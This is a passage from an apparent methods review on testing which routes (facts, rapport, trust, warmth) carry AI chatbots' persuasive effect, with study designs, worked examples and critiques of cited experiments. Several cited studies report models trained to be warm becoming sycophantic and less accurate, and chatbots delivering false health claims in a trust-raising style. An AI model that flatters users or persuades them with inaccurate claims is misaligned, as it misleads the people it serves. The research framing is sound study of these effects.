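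The Just-the-Facts version comes close to removing rapport. The AI's first messages scored 1.42 standard deviations lower on rapport and common ground than in the standard version, with no significant change in facts and evidence, and belief fell about as much. So this kind of warmth isn't necessary for a large effect. It might still contribute, because the interval includes a loss of up to 3.7 points, about a third of the standard fall, and the experiment could reliably detect only losses of at least 6 to 7 points. The coding also measures only what the AI wrote, not how participants felt about it.

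The Concise version is directly relevant to the claim-count theory because it cut the average conversation from 1,226 words to 588 and the number of claims from 26.2 to 17.7, without a detectable loss of effect. At the 0.30 pp per claim from the 2025 experiments, 8.5 fewer claims should have reduced the effect by about 2.6 points, which lies outside the interval. At the 0.17 pp that follows from the speed experiment, the reduction would have been 1.4 points, which is just inside it. Costello and colleagues suggest that the relevance of the counterevidence may matter more than the amount, which is the second of the three explanations for why claims persuade.

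The two restrictions also differed greatly in severity. Over three replies, 588 words is nearly 200 words each, more than three times what Hackenburg and colleagues allowed their restricted AI. A believer who has just explained her reasons also gives the AI something specific to rebut, which someone with a vague opinion on a housing policy does not, and a few well-chosen facts may be enough to rebut it. It is quite possible that cutting the first few hundred words barely reduces persuasion and that cutting more reduces it noticeably.

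The second experiment, with GPT-5.2 and 903 participants, tested the effect of removing the dialogue. A single message tailored to the participant's reasons reduced belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for the full conversation. After subtracting the fall in the neutral group, the single message kept an estimated 79% of the effect (58% to 101%). Tailoring may matter more than dialogue. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* examined theories about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and found that a conversation with an AI reduced belief compared with control conditions, including a fixed fact sheet. But a fact sheet lacks both tailoring and dialogue, so that comparison can't separate their effects.

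Costello and colleagues also fitted a mediation model to the first experiment. Facts and evidence predicted larger falls in belief (4.85 points per standard deviation), as did citing sources and experts (3.24), while rapport did not (−0.11, with an interval from −2.19 to 1.86). This fits the experimental results, but the size of the estimates is a reason for caution. In the model, removing facts reduced the fall in belief by 11.1 points through the facts-and-evidence route alone, more than the total reduction found in the experiment. The five routes together give a reduction of about 16 points. For that to be right, the No Facts instruction must also have added about 9 points to the fall in some unexplained way. More probably, the b coefficients are too large, or the model extrapolates badly because conversations without facts had little in common with the others.

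### Changing the label on the partner

Researchers can test the role of trust by changing who people think they are talking to, since they can't delete trust from a conversation the way they can delete facts. If an AI persuades people because they consider it objective, telling them it is human should make it less persuasive.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". GPT-4o wrote the messages to both groups. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and belief in other poorly supported claims by about 5, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers conclude that the persuasion comes from the message and doesn't depend on the messenger being an AI.

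The second half of that conclusion is sound, at least for these topics, but the result doesn't show that trust is unimportant. The "expert" label presented the partner as both human and knowledgeable. People may trust a human less than an AI and an expert more than a non-expert, and these differences could cancel out. The deception also worked only partly. Among participants with the "expert" label, 45% clearly wrote about their partner as a human, 21% suspected an AI and the rest wrote too little to tell. If the rest were split in the same proportions, about two thirds believed the label, and a real difference of 2 points would have been measured as 1.4.

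Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found a large difference with theories about COVID-19. They recruited Britons and Americans with negative views of the vaccine, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the replies. Belief fell by 7.1 points when participants thought they were talking to an AI and by 12.9 when they thought they were talking to a person. In a control conversation about the fire department, it rose by 0.8. Participants also saw the AI as less neutral and more threatening to their freedom and self-image. The supplement to the study's preprint divides the human label's advantage as follows:

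| Part of the human label's advantage | Points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Through perceived neutrality | 3.86 | 2.14 to 5.91 |
| Through less threat to freedom | 0.75 | −0.02 to 1.87 |
| Through less threat to self-image | −0.26 | −1.11 to 0.28 |
| Direct effect | 1.73 | −1.99 to 5.49 |
| Total | 6.08 | 2.12 to 10.05 |

On these figures, perceived neutrality accounts for 63% of the total effect. As usual, random assignment supports only the first step, from label to perceived neutrality. The second step could be reversed, with persuasion raising perceived neutrality, because someone who has just changed her mind has a good reason to call her partner objective.

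The human label also came with a backstory (as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker) and artificial delays before replies. To keep the wording comparable, Ballot and colleagues had a second model rewrite the replies in both groups to sound human, with small errors and no compliments. This may have put the AI label at a disadvantage, because people expect a chatbot to be polite.

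The exclusions matter more for the main result than any of this, because they affected only one group. The researchers dropped 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of those given the human label. No one in the AI group could be excluded for this reason. Ballot and colleagues compared the excluded people with the rest on demographics and initial belief, but not on how much their beliefs changed. The human label's advantage falls from 5.9 points to 4.0 if the excluded people's beliefs changed as little as the AI group's did, and to 1.7 if they didn't change at all.

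*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports the opposite result on lighter topics. In experiments by Tomaino and Jung, participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to a chatbot and others thought they were talking to another participant, but a language model wrote every reply. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in trying to persuade a machine whose position they assume is fixed, so they defend their own view less and become more open to the other one.

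Reduced counterarguing would be a route to persuasion that involves neither better arguments nor greater trust. The evidence doesn't establish that arguing less causes persuasion, because people who are already being persuaded also argue less. The label may also change other beliefs, such as how much participants think their partner knows about exercise compared with a stranger from the same survey. Ballot and colleagues found no significant difference in counterarguing between their labels, though there seems to have been slightly more with the AI label.

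The three studies don't necessarily conflict, because they compared the AI with different people (an expert in one, a trainee in another and a fellow participant in the third) and used topics that mattered to participants to different degrees. With such different comparisons, there is no general answer to whether the AI label helps.

A label can also change the arguments in a live conversation, because it may affect what participants write, and the model responds to what they write. For example, a participant who raises objections gets rebuttals instead of new points in favour. Even if the model has the same instructions under both labels, a difference in persuasion may therefore partly reflect different arguments. Researchers can check for this by comparing the transcripts. They can also avoid it by showing both groups the same prewritten message, but then participants can't argue back.

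Another way to restrict trust is to keep the AI label and make the AI look biased. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT had three replies in which to talk people out of a misconception about economics, and it persuaded them less when they had reason to think it politically biased. This avoids comparing an AI with a person, but suspicion of bias can both lower trust and prompt people to look for flaws in the arguments. To separate these effects, researchers would need to measure trust before the conversation and count the objections participants raise during it.

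## Randomizing arguments and manner separately

A removal experiment changes one part of a conversation. Researchers who randomly assign both the arguments and the AI's manner can measure the effect of each and find out whether warmth makes a good case more persuasive. Estimating an indirect effect from such results requires further assumptions. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) sets out those assumptions for four ways of manipulating a mediator.

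### Four designs

| Design | Steps | What it identifies | Extra assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | Randomize the conversation for everyone. For a random half, also set the mediator. | The indirect effect within bounds, or exactly if there is no interaction | For the exact value, no interaction in any participant |
| Parallel encouragement | As above, but nudge the mediator up, down or not at all instead of setting it. | Bounds, both for everyone and for the people the nudge can move | The nudge moves nobody the wrong way |
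| Crossover | Give everyone both conversations in random order. In the later one, hold the mediator at its earlier value. | The exact indirect effect | The earlier conversation leaves no trace |
| Crossover encouragement | As above, but only nudge a random group towards their earlier value. | The exact effect for people who return to that value only when nudged | No trace, and the nudge drives nobody away from the earlier value |

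All four designs also require that the manipulation affect the attitude only through the mediator. If researchers raise a participant's rapport to 5, she must respond as she would have if it had reached 5 without their intervention.

In the parallel design, researchers estimate the total effect from the half of participants whose rapport develops naturally. They set the level of rapport for the other half and estimate the controlled direct effect at each level. Subtracting the average controlled direct effect from the total effect gives the indirect effect, as long as a one-point change in rapport would have the same effect on any given person after either conversation.

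The earlier rapport equations violate that condition. The total effect is 11, and the controlled direct effect is 7 at a rapport of 3 and 9 at a rapport of 5. If researchers use the two levels equally often, the subtraction gives 11 − 8 = 3, but the true indirect effects are 4 after the persuasive conversation and 2 after the neutral one. Researchers could detect this interaction by comparing the two controlled direct effects, but that comparison misses interactions that cancel out across people. Imai and colleagues construct a population in which the average interaction is zero and the subtraction gives 0, although the true indirect effect is 1, the largest possible for a yes-or-no outcome.

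Without the no-interaction assumption, researchers can estimate only a range for the indirect effect. Imai and colleagues simulated a population based on the immigration experiment by Brader, Valentino and Suhay, with a true indirect effect through anxiety of 0.301 in the treatment condition. Randomizing only the news story would place that effect between −0.175 and 0.825, no matter how many people took part. The parallel design narrows the range to 0.090 to 0.693, which is still wide but shows that the effect is positive.

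Researchers can't set a person's anxiety or rapport directly, so the encouragement version is more realistic. They might ask some participants to swap a few personal stories with the AI before it starts to argue. In the simulation, this design gives a range of 0.026 to 0.718 for everyone. The design fails if the encouragement lowers rapport for some people, and small talk with an AI could easily irritate someone who came to discuss housing policy.

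The crossover design is attractive because it lets researchers come close to observing the rating that nobody normally gives. In the rapport example, a participant who has the neutral conversation feels a rapport of 3. If researchers then hold her rapport at 3 during the persuasive conversation, she rates the policy at 50. People who start with the persuasive conversation rate it at 54, so the indirect effect is 4.

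This design suits persuasion poorly because people remember arguments. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, roughly 40% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. Suppose participants have the persuasive conversation, wait a month and then have the neutral one with their rapport held at 5. With no carryover from the first conversation, they would rate the policy at 45. If 40% of the original 11 points remains, they rate it at 49.4, and the estimated indirect effect in the neutral condition is 6.4 instead of 2. Imai and colleagues cite a survey experiment on immigration with little carryover after two weeks, but that experiment only varied which immigrants a question asked about. Nudging rapport instead of setting it doesn't help, since the crossover encouragement design also assumes no carryover.

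The problem mostly affects people who have the persuasive conversation first. A neutral chat about gardening should have little effect on opinions about housing, so people who start with that chat can still provide the missing rating, while a separate group starts with the persuasive conversation. Researchers can partly test whether the first conversation has a lasting effect by not manipulating rapport in some people's second conversation and comparing their attitudes with those of people who had that same conversation first. They would still have to keep rapport from growing as people get used to the AI, which may be harder.

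### A two-by-two study

Features of the AI's messages are much easier to set than feelings. Suppose researchers want to know whether warmth makes an AI's case for a housing policy more persuasive, and whether it helps strong arguments more than weak ones. They could proceed as follows:

1. Write about 30 arguments for the policy, each with one accurate, checkable claim. Have a separate group of people rate their strength, and keep the six strongest and the six weakest. Both sets then have the same claim density.
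2. Write up each set as plain text of the same length.
3. Have a language model rewrite each text twice, once warmly and once neutrally.
4. Check that every claim survives in both versions.
5. Ask participants for their first rating and background, then randomly assign them to one of the four versions or to a chat about a neutral topic.
6. Have the AI present the six arguments in a fixed order, one per turn. It may acknowledge replies briefly in its assigned manner but may not add arguments.
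7. Ask for the final rating, then for ratings of the AI, and finish with a short factual quiz.

The restriction in step 6 makes the conversation less natural. Without it, people would write different things to a warm AI than to a neutral one, and the AI would answer with different arguments.

For step 3, researchers can adapt the instructions published by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They prompted GPT-4o to make text warmer by expressing empathy, reassurance and closeness, while preserving all factual details and adding as little as possible. They then used a separate prompt to strip the warmth from the warm text and make a cold version. This order is a good idea because any claim lost in the warm rewriting will be missing from both versions.

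Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed a random sample of 50 warm and 50 cold rewrites by hand. That is reasonable for thousands of training examples, but finding no errors in 50 rewrites is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. A study with a few dozen scripts should check them all. A language model that isn't told which version it is reading can list the claims in each, and people can then resolve any mismatches. They should also look for claims that one version states more weakly. "Rents fell by 8%" may become "rents seem to have eased a little", and a reassuring phrase can make a cost sound smaller without changing the figure.

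Suppose the average final ratings are:

| | Neutral manner | Warm manner | Effect of warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak arguments | 53 | 55 | 2 |
| Strong arguments | 58 | 63 | 5 |
| Effect of strength | 5 | 8 | Interaction: 3 |

Stronger arguments add 6.5 percentage points on average and warmth adds 3.5. Warmth adds 5 points when the arguments are strong (63 − 58) and 2 when they are weak (55 − 53), so the interaction is 3 points. Going from weak and neutral to strong and warm adds 10 points: 5 from strength alone, 2 from warmth alone and 3 from the interaction. Warmth's share of the total is therefore 20% if only its separate effect is counted, or 50% if the interaction is included.

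Detecting the interaction takes far more people than detecting a simple difference. For a 5% two-sided test with 80% power, the number needed in each cell is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × k × SD² / effect²

where k is the number of cell averages in the comparison and SD is the standard deviation of final ratings after adjusting for the first rating. With an SD of 15, a 5-point difference between two cells requires 7.84 × 2 × 225 / 25 ≈ 141 people per cell. The 3-point interaction requires 7.84 × 4 × 225 / 9 = 784 per cell, or 3,136 in all, before counting the control group. The interaction is smaller, and each of its four averages adds sampling error. With only 141 people per cell, the study would detect it about 22% of the time. An interaction half as large would need four times as many people, so a small study that finds none has shown very little.

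These effects are controlled, because the researchers chose the manner. To learn how much of the benefit of strong arguments would normally pass through warmth, they also need to know how often the AI writes warmly when no manner is assigned. Suppose it does so in 80% of the texts with strong arguments and 30% of those with weak ones. Average attitudes would then be 0.8 × 63 + 0.2 × 58 = 62 for strong arguments and 0.3 × 55 + 0.7 × 53 = 53.6 for weak ones, a total effect of 8.4 points. If the texts with strong arguments were warm only 30% of the time, like those with weak ones, their average would be 0.3 × 63 + 0.7 × 58 = 59.5, so the indirect effect through warmth is 62 − 59.5 = 2.5 points.

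This calculation avoids the cross-world assumption about listeners. The AI writes the texts before software assigns readers to them, so its manner cannot depend on who will read them. The calculation still assumes that the AI's own warm texts resemble the scripted ones.

### One feature rarely changes alone

Telling or training a persuasive AI to be warm would be simpler than using scripts, but it would probably change the AI's arguments too. In a later version of their work, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models on warm rewrites of 3,667 chatbot replies. The rewriting prompt required every fact to stay the same, but on questions with known answers, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals', and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief.

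Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold rewrites of the same conversations, and those models did about as well as the original models or better. They concluded that warmth itself probably caused the warm models' loss of accuracy. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They also trained models on the original replies without rewriting them, a control that the earlier work lacked. These models often lost as much accuracy as the warm ones or more. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, fell by 9 points whether it was trained on the warm replies or the original ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to the mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions.

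Their control is an improvement, but "Warmth is not the root cause" goes too far. It does not explain why cold training on similar data did no harm in the earlier work. Shi and colleagues also found that a warm prompt, with no training, cut GPT-4o-mini's score on trivia questions from 73% to 62%. The same prompt raised Llama's score on a mathematics test from 39% to 65% and halved its score on medical reasoning. A persuasion researcher doesn't need to settle the cause, only to know that making a model warmer can change its accuracy in either direction, by an amount that depends on the model and the topic.

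Changing the substance of an AI's replies can also change their manner. *FIGS* (2026) describes tests of eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A system prompt that put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but it also made seven significantly more likely to reply too coldly. Two of the four assistants tested with a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still became colder. An experiment that instructs one AI to "stick to the facts" may therefore also reduce rapport.

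Fixing the text in advance avoids much of this problem. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports an experiment that did this while varying the chatbot's manner and correctness independently. Each of 199 participants answered six difficult trivia questions while a chatbot displayed its own answer, which was right for three questions and wrong for the other three. The warm chatbot's opening answers were rewrites of the neutral ones. Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, so the manipulation worked, although the neutral chatbot also scored above the midpoint.

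Warmth roughly doubled the odds that participants agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers (p = 0.03), which is the result Yazan and colleagues emphasize. But warmth increased agreement with right answers by almost as much (p = 0.057), and two p-values just either side of 0.05 are not evidence that the effects differ. The data fit a simpler account: people agree with a warm chatbot more often whether or not it is right. The regressions also adjust for participants' confidence, trust and use of other sources, all measured after the chatbot's answer appeared. Warmth could have changed any of these, so the adjusted estimates may be biased.

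Even with the facts fixed, every warm answer opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. The experiment estimates the combined effect of these features. Researchers would have to vary praise and friendliness separately to find out whether either matters.

### Features hidden in a text

*Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (Fong and Grimmer, 2023) explains that randomly assigning texts to readers shows the effect of receiving one text instead of another, but not the effect of a feature such as warmth, because other features that tend to accompany it may also influence readers. To isolate the feature's effect, researchers must either measure and adjust for those other features or assume that they don't matter. Fong and Grimmer recommend using many versions of a text, so that the effect of a memorable phrase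 in one version isn't mistaken for an effect of the feature.

In the two-by-two study, that would mean perhaps 50 versions per cell instead of one. Accidental differences would then tend to average out, but systematic ones would remain. If every warm version contains praise, for example, no number of versions can separate the effect of warmth from the effect of praise.

Measuring every relevant feature of a text by hand is impractical, so Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, use a language model's internal representation of the text. An open model such as Llama 3 generates the texts, or reproduces existing ones, and the researchers save the internal numbers from which it produces the words. A statistical procedure extracts from these numbers the features, other than warmth, that help predict readers' responses. The researchers then compare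 texts that differ in warmth but are similar in those other features.

Such a comparison needs overlap, meaning that warm and neutral texts must both exist for each combination of the other features. The representation also encodes warmth, so an analyst who adjusted for all of it would have nothing left to compare. Imai and Nakamura designed their estimator to avoid this problem, and it did better than earlier methods in simulations. In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026), the researcher instead defines the content to preserve, and an algorithm then searches for influential changes only in the rest. This resembles warm rewriting, except that the algorithm chooses the wording.

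These methods adjust for what is in the text. They can't show whether warmth worked by making readers like the AI or by making them read more carefully, so researchers still need to measure readers' perceptions.

### A conversational chatbot with false information

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify* (2026), randomized a chatbot's manner and measured participants' perceptions to explain its effect. They told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one prompt from a prepared list and received false information in either a highly conversational or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer.

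The experiment crossed the two styles with four ways of checking the answer. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes them:

- no way to check;
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong;
- a verification button that participants had to click to continue;
- a verification button that they could click if they wished.

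Participants trusted the more conversational chatbot more. The icon alone made no difference, but people who clicked a verification button found the information less credible. The condition in which everyone had to click gives better evidence that clicking lowered credibility. When clicking was optional, nearly half of the participants clicked, and they may have been more sceptical to begin with.

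Liao and Sundar explain the effect of style through the "negative machine heuristic", the belief that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. A conversational style weakened this belief, and trust rose. An abstract for an earlier conference presentation, with the same design and number of participants, attributes the effect to the "social presence heuristic" instead. Liao and Sundar may well have found evidence for both, since a chatbot that seems less like a machine probably also seems more like a companion. But if the two perceptions rise together, a mediation analysis cannot easily show which one matters, and random assignment supports only the step from style to perception, not the step from perception to trust.

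The information was always false, so the experiment can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true from false or more trusting of everything. Adding a condition with accurate information would distinguish these possibilities, but the existing design, with about 60 people in each of the eight combinations, could already detect only large interactions.

### Checks, preregistration and consent

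Before the main study, researchers should ask a separate group of people to rate how warm each text is and how strong its reasons are. Warm rewriting should raise the warmth rating and leave the strength rating nearly unchanged. A non-significant difference in strength ratings in a small pilot doesn't show that they are nearly unchanged. Researchers should decide how large a difference they can tolerate, say 3 points out of 100, and recruit enough people to rule out anything larger. A difference in perceived strength might come from altered claims or from a halo effect, and the claim-by-claim comparison helps distinguish the two.

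Researchers should collect the same ratings in the main study as in the pilot, because a text that seems warm to a pilot reader may annoy someone who disagrees with it. They should not drop participants who failed to notice the warmth, since noticing it is an effect of the treatment.

A preregistration, which is a plan published before data collection, should specify:

- the main comparison, such as the 3-point interaction or the average effect of warmth, and the sample size it requires;
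- all the texts, the rewriting prompts and the rule for rejecting a rewrite;
- the mediators, the questions that measure them and which one is primary;
- exclusion rules that use only information from before random assignment, and a plan for missing final ratings;
- how the analysis will treat different versions of a text, so that 3,000 readers of four scripts don't count as evidence about warmth in general;
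- what the researchers will conclude if warmth turns out to have changed perceived argument strength.

An AI that deliberately builds rapport also raises ethical questions, because participants may tell it things they would not write in a survey. In the consent form, researchers can explain that participants will talk with an AI, that it may try to change their minds and that researchers have chosen how it behaves, without revealing which manner they will get. Warning people about persuasion need not spoil the experiment. In the conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, though the estimate was imprecise. The AI should not ask for intimate details, and it should have instructions for responding to anyone who appears distressed.

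Afterwards, researchers should tell participants that the warmth was part of the experiment, which arguments were weak and what the case against the policy is. If the AI gave false information, they should correct each false claim, especially those about health, because a general statement that some of it was wrong leaves people to guess which part. Asking participants to rate their attitudes again after the debriefing would show whether it worked. Participants should then be able to withdraw their data, including the transcript.

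## Routes that change during a conversation and after it

Scripts stop an AI from adapting to its listener, but ordinary chatbots adapt with every message. A listener who starts to trust the AI may stop raising objections. The AI then offers new evidence instead of defending its last point, and the new evidence may raise her trust further. A single trust rating at the end of the conversation records only the final level. Two people may both finish with a trust of 70 out of 100, one after trusting the AI from the start and the other after doubting it until the last message. Only the first person's trust could have made the early arguments more convincing.

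An experiment outside persuasion supports the link from the listener to the AI. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) took conversations from a game, rewrote one of the player's messages while keeping everything before it the same, and compared the assistant's next turns. The rewriting changed the kind of reply the assistant gave, and this held for four models from three providers.

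*What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) illustrates the consequence with a chatbot instructed to be uncivil. A therapist calms it down, while an internet troll insults it and the exchange escalates. Both get the same chatbot, but each helps create the incivility she experiences.

### Feedback over three turns

Suppose 200 people each have a three-turn conversation with an AI. After the first turn, half have high trust in the AI and half have low trust, as if assigned at random. In the second turn, each person either objects or doesn't. The AI answers an objection with a rebuttal and otherwise offers new evidence, which is worth 10 points more than a rebuttal. Trust then changes again, and the third turn is the same for everyone.

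| Trust after turn 1 | Reply in turn 2 | People | Number with high trust after turn 2 | Final attitude if later trust is low | Final attitude if later trust is high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | No objection | 80 | 60 | 52 | 56 |
| High | Objection | 20 | 5 | 42 | 46 |
| Low | No objection | 40 | 30 | 50 | 54 |
| Low | Objection | 60 | 15 | 40 | 44 |

High trust throughout adds 10 points compared with low trust throughout. Early trust adds 2 points directly and later trust adds 4. The remaining 4 points arise because early trust stops 40 in every 100 people from objecting, and each of them gains 10 points from hearing new evidence.

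Neither of the obvious analyses gives the 10 points. If the analyst ignores the replies, she compares the 65 people whose trust was high both times (average attitude 55.2) with the 55 whose trust was low both times (41.8) and gets 13.4, which is too high because 60 of the 65 heard new evidence, compared with only 10 of the 55. If she compares people who gave the same reply, she gets 56 − 50 = 6 or 46 − 40 = 6, which is too low because holding the reply constant removes the 4 points that early trust added by preventing objections. The reply is both a confounder of later trust and a consequence of early trust, so she can't leave it out or simply adjust for it.

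The g-formula, which Robins introduced in 1986, solves the problem by taking the steps in order:

1. Estimate how often people object at each level of early trust. With high early trust, 80% don't object and 20% do.
2. Find the average attitude for each reply when trust is high both times, which is 56 without an objection and 46 with one.
3. Combine the two: 0.8 × 56 + 0.2 × 46 = 54.
4. Do the same for low trust: 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 40 = 44. The difference is 10.

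Weighting also gives a difference of 10. It weights each person by the inverse of the probability of her later trust level, given her reply. High later trust followed 75% of replies without an objection and 25% of objections, so the 60 people who didn't object get a weight of 4/3 and the 5 who did get a weight of 4. The two groups count as 80 and 20 people, which restores the mix of replies that high early trust produced.

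Both methods need a trust rating after every turn and a code for every reply. The g-formula also needs a good model of replies and attitudes at each step, and weighting needs a good model of trust. Weights multiply over turns, so a person whose trust took the unlikely value at six turns, with a weight of 4 each time, could count 4⁶ = 4,096 times. Both methods also assume that the recorded history includes every common cause of later trust and the final attitude. Fresh and Shin doubt that a transcript can capture all of these causes, because it may miss changes in the listener's beliefs or attention. They add that a full history is often unique, which leaves no other conversation to compare it with. Grouping histories by a few features, such as tone and topic, makes comparisons possible but mixes conversations that may differ in other ways.

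The 10 points measure the effect of trust on attitudes. To find how much of the persuasion passed through trust, the analyst also needs to know how the persuasive conversation changed the course of trust. If it moved 30 people in every 100 from low trust throughout to high trust throughout, the interventional indirect effect would be 0.3 × 10 = 3 points. *Efficient and flexible causal mediation with time-varying mediators, treatments, and confounders* (Díaz, Williams and Rudolph, 2022) extends interventional effects to repeated measurements in this way and applies the method to a trial of two medications for opioid use disorder, with craving as the mediator. Letting the a and b coefficients vary over time is not enough by itself. *Estimation and Inference for the Mediation Effect in a Time-varying Mediation Model* (2020) does this with data on smoking cessation, but could not rule out confounders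 that the treatment itself had changed.

### A coin toss before every message

Researchers can avoid modelling why the AI said what it said by randomizing what it is told to do in each reply. Before each of six replies, for example, software could tell the AI, with equal probability, either to give a new fact or to acknowledge the listener's point. People assigned a fact in the third reply and people assigned an acknowledgement would then differ only by chance in trust and everything else up to that point. The difference in their final attitudes is the effect of the third instruction, including any effect it has through later replies.

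Fresh and Shin recommend this design, which resembles medical trials that randomize patients again at several decision points. The researchers need to record the options, their probabilities and the conversation so far. The probabilities can depend on the conversation, because the analyst can weight by the known probabilities. For example, facts could be more likely after a question.

The design uses participants efficiently because each person is randomized at every turn. If 1,000 people all stay for six turns and the standard deviation is 15 points, the margin of error is about 1.9 points for the effect at one turn and 0.8 points for the average effect over all six.

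Randomizing messages, like randomizing whole texts, does not separate the effects of the features within them. The same words can also mean different things at different points in a conversation. In Fresh and Shin's example, "I understand your concern about democratic institutions" sounds sincere after a respectful exchange and patronizing after a series of dismissive replies.

Trust after each message is still not randomized. *Dynamic Causal Mediation Analysis for Intensive Longitudinal Data* (Qian, 2025) makes this problem more manageable by estimating how much of each treatment's effect on the final outcome passed through the first mediator measurement after it. In a conversation, that measurement would be the trust rating immediately after each randomized message. An unmeasured cause of both trust and attitude can still bias the estimate.

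### Asking for ratings along the way

All of these methods interrupt the conversation to measure trust. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) measured belief this way in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asking people to rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100 after every message from GPT-5. A clustering algorithm divided 84 of the participants into two groups. In one group of 44, ratings moved about 4 points on average. In the other 40 people, they moved about 44 points, mostly early on, and then drifted part of the way back.

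The early movement is more informative than the division into two types of people. Moore and colleagues say that the groups mainly reflect how far people moved overall, and a grouping algorithm can split even a smooth range of responses into a low half and a high half. Their analysis of rhetoric also makes little use of timing, because it relates each person's total change to the average amount of logic, emotion and authority in the AI's messages. It therefore can't show which message moved a person.

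Repeated questions can change behaviour and may encourage people to keep their answers stable. Someone who has just given a rating of 35 may defend that number in her next message, and the AI will then respond to the defence. Researchers can measure this effect by randomly assigning some people to answer during the conversation and others only at the end. They can also ask each person just once, at a randomly chosen turn. This still shows how the average rating changes over the conversation, but researchers then can't use the g-formula or weighting, which need several ratings from the same person.

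Timing is most informative when researchers control an event during the conversation. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants and a second AI agent were both targets of persuasion, and participants rated their acceptance at each turn. In two conditions, acceptance jumped between the second and third turns, when the second agent gave in. In another condition, it did not rise significantly at that point.

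### When the transcript gives the outcome away

Inferring from the text when persuasion happened takes fewer resources. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. They trained the probes on roughly 100 dialogues per category, which GPT-4o wrote and a small Llama model processed. They then tested how well a probe could tell successful from unsuccessful persuasion after each turn.

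The probe did best at turns 8 to 12 in conversations where one person asked another to donate to charity, which typically lasted about 20 turns. In a set of shorter dialogues between AI agents, it did best in the last one or two turns and separated the outcomes perfectly at the second-to-last turn.

These peaks show when the text reveals the outcome, which may be later than when someone changed her mind. The human donors typically announced their decision around the middle of the conversation, and the AI agents stayed sceptical until the end. In the study by Moore and colleagues, people's ratings changed early, but ratings could register a change before people said anything about it. The probe also responds to pleasantries. In one failed conversation, its estimate of success rose when the participants wished each other a nice day.

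The human dataset contained few failures, so Jaipersaud and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write more. Some of the probe's accuracy may therefore come from distinguishing AI-written text from human text. Neither dataset contains an AI persuading a person, so the result provides little evidence about when that happens. Probes may still help researchers choose which moments in thousands of transcripts to examine more closely.

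### Four conversations in four weeks

Feedback can also run from one conversation to the next. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italians talked with the same AI model about the same topic once a week for four weeks. The topics were climate change, health misinformation and anxiety about mathematics. After each conversation, participants rated how strong their own initial arguments were, how much the conversation had changed their views and how human the AI seemed. They also divided an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity.

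People who rated their initial arguments highly mostly continued to do so, even though many reported that the AI had changed their views to some extent. The researchers' best predictive models, which used background, personality and features of the conversation, explained 44% of the variation in perceived humanness, 34% in felt opinion change, 26% in conviction and 24% in the donation. So a route that explains why people feel influenced may not explain what they do.

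But these percentages measure how predictable each answer is, not how strongly the AI affected it. If answers to the donation question were noisier, they would be harder to predict even if the AI influenced donations just as much. The donation was also hypothetical. All participants talked with an AI, so there is no control group to show how answering the same questions for four weeks would change people's answers without one.

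The stability of conviction is also weaker evidence than it looks, and this design cannot establish the "only" in the paper's title. Participants first rated their conviction after the first conversation, so the data would not show a large initial shift. The interface offered ready-made challenges such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?", which may have encouraged resistance. Only 814 of the 2,545 people in the initial sample completed all four sessions.

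Trust in AI was among the strongest predictors of how much participants felt their opinions had changed. Participants reported their trust before each conversation, so earlier conversations could have affected it, but the one that followed could not. Carrillo and colleagues treat trust as a stable trait, but a weekly version of the three-turn analysis would treat it as both a result of last week's conversation and a cause of this week's response.

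### Staying longer

Engagement is a mediator, because a persuasive AI may hold people's attention for longer. It is also a measure of dose, because every extra turn delivers more of the treatment, and a source of selection, because the people who stay may be easier to persuade.

Suppose each turn moves open-minded people by 1 point and guarded people by 0.5, and that open-minded people stay for eight turns and guarded people for four. Open-minded people then move 8 points in total, and guarded people move 2. Comparing the long conversations with the short ones suggests that four extra turns add 6 points, or 1.5 per turn, which is twice the true average and more than a turn moves either group.

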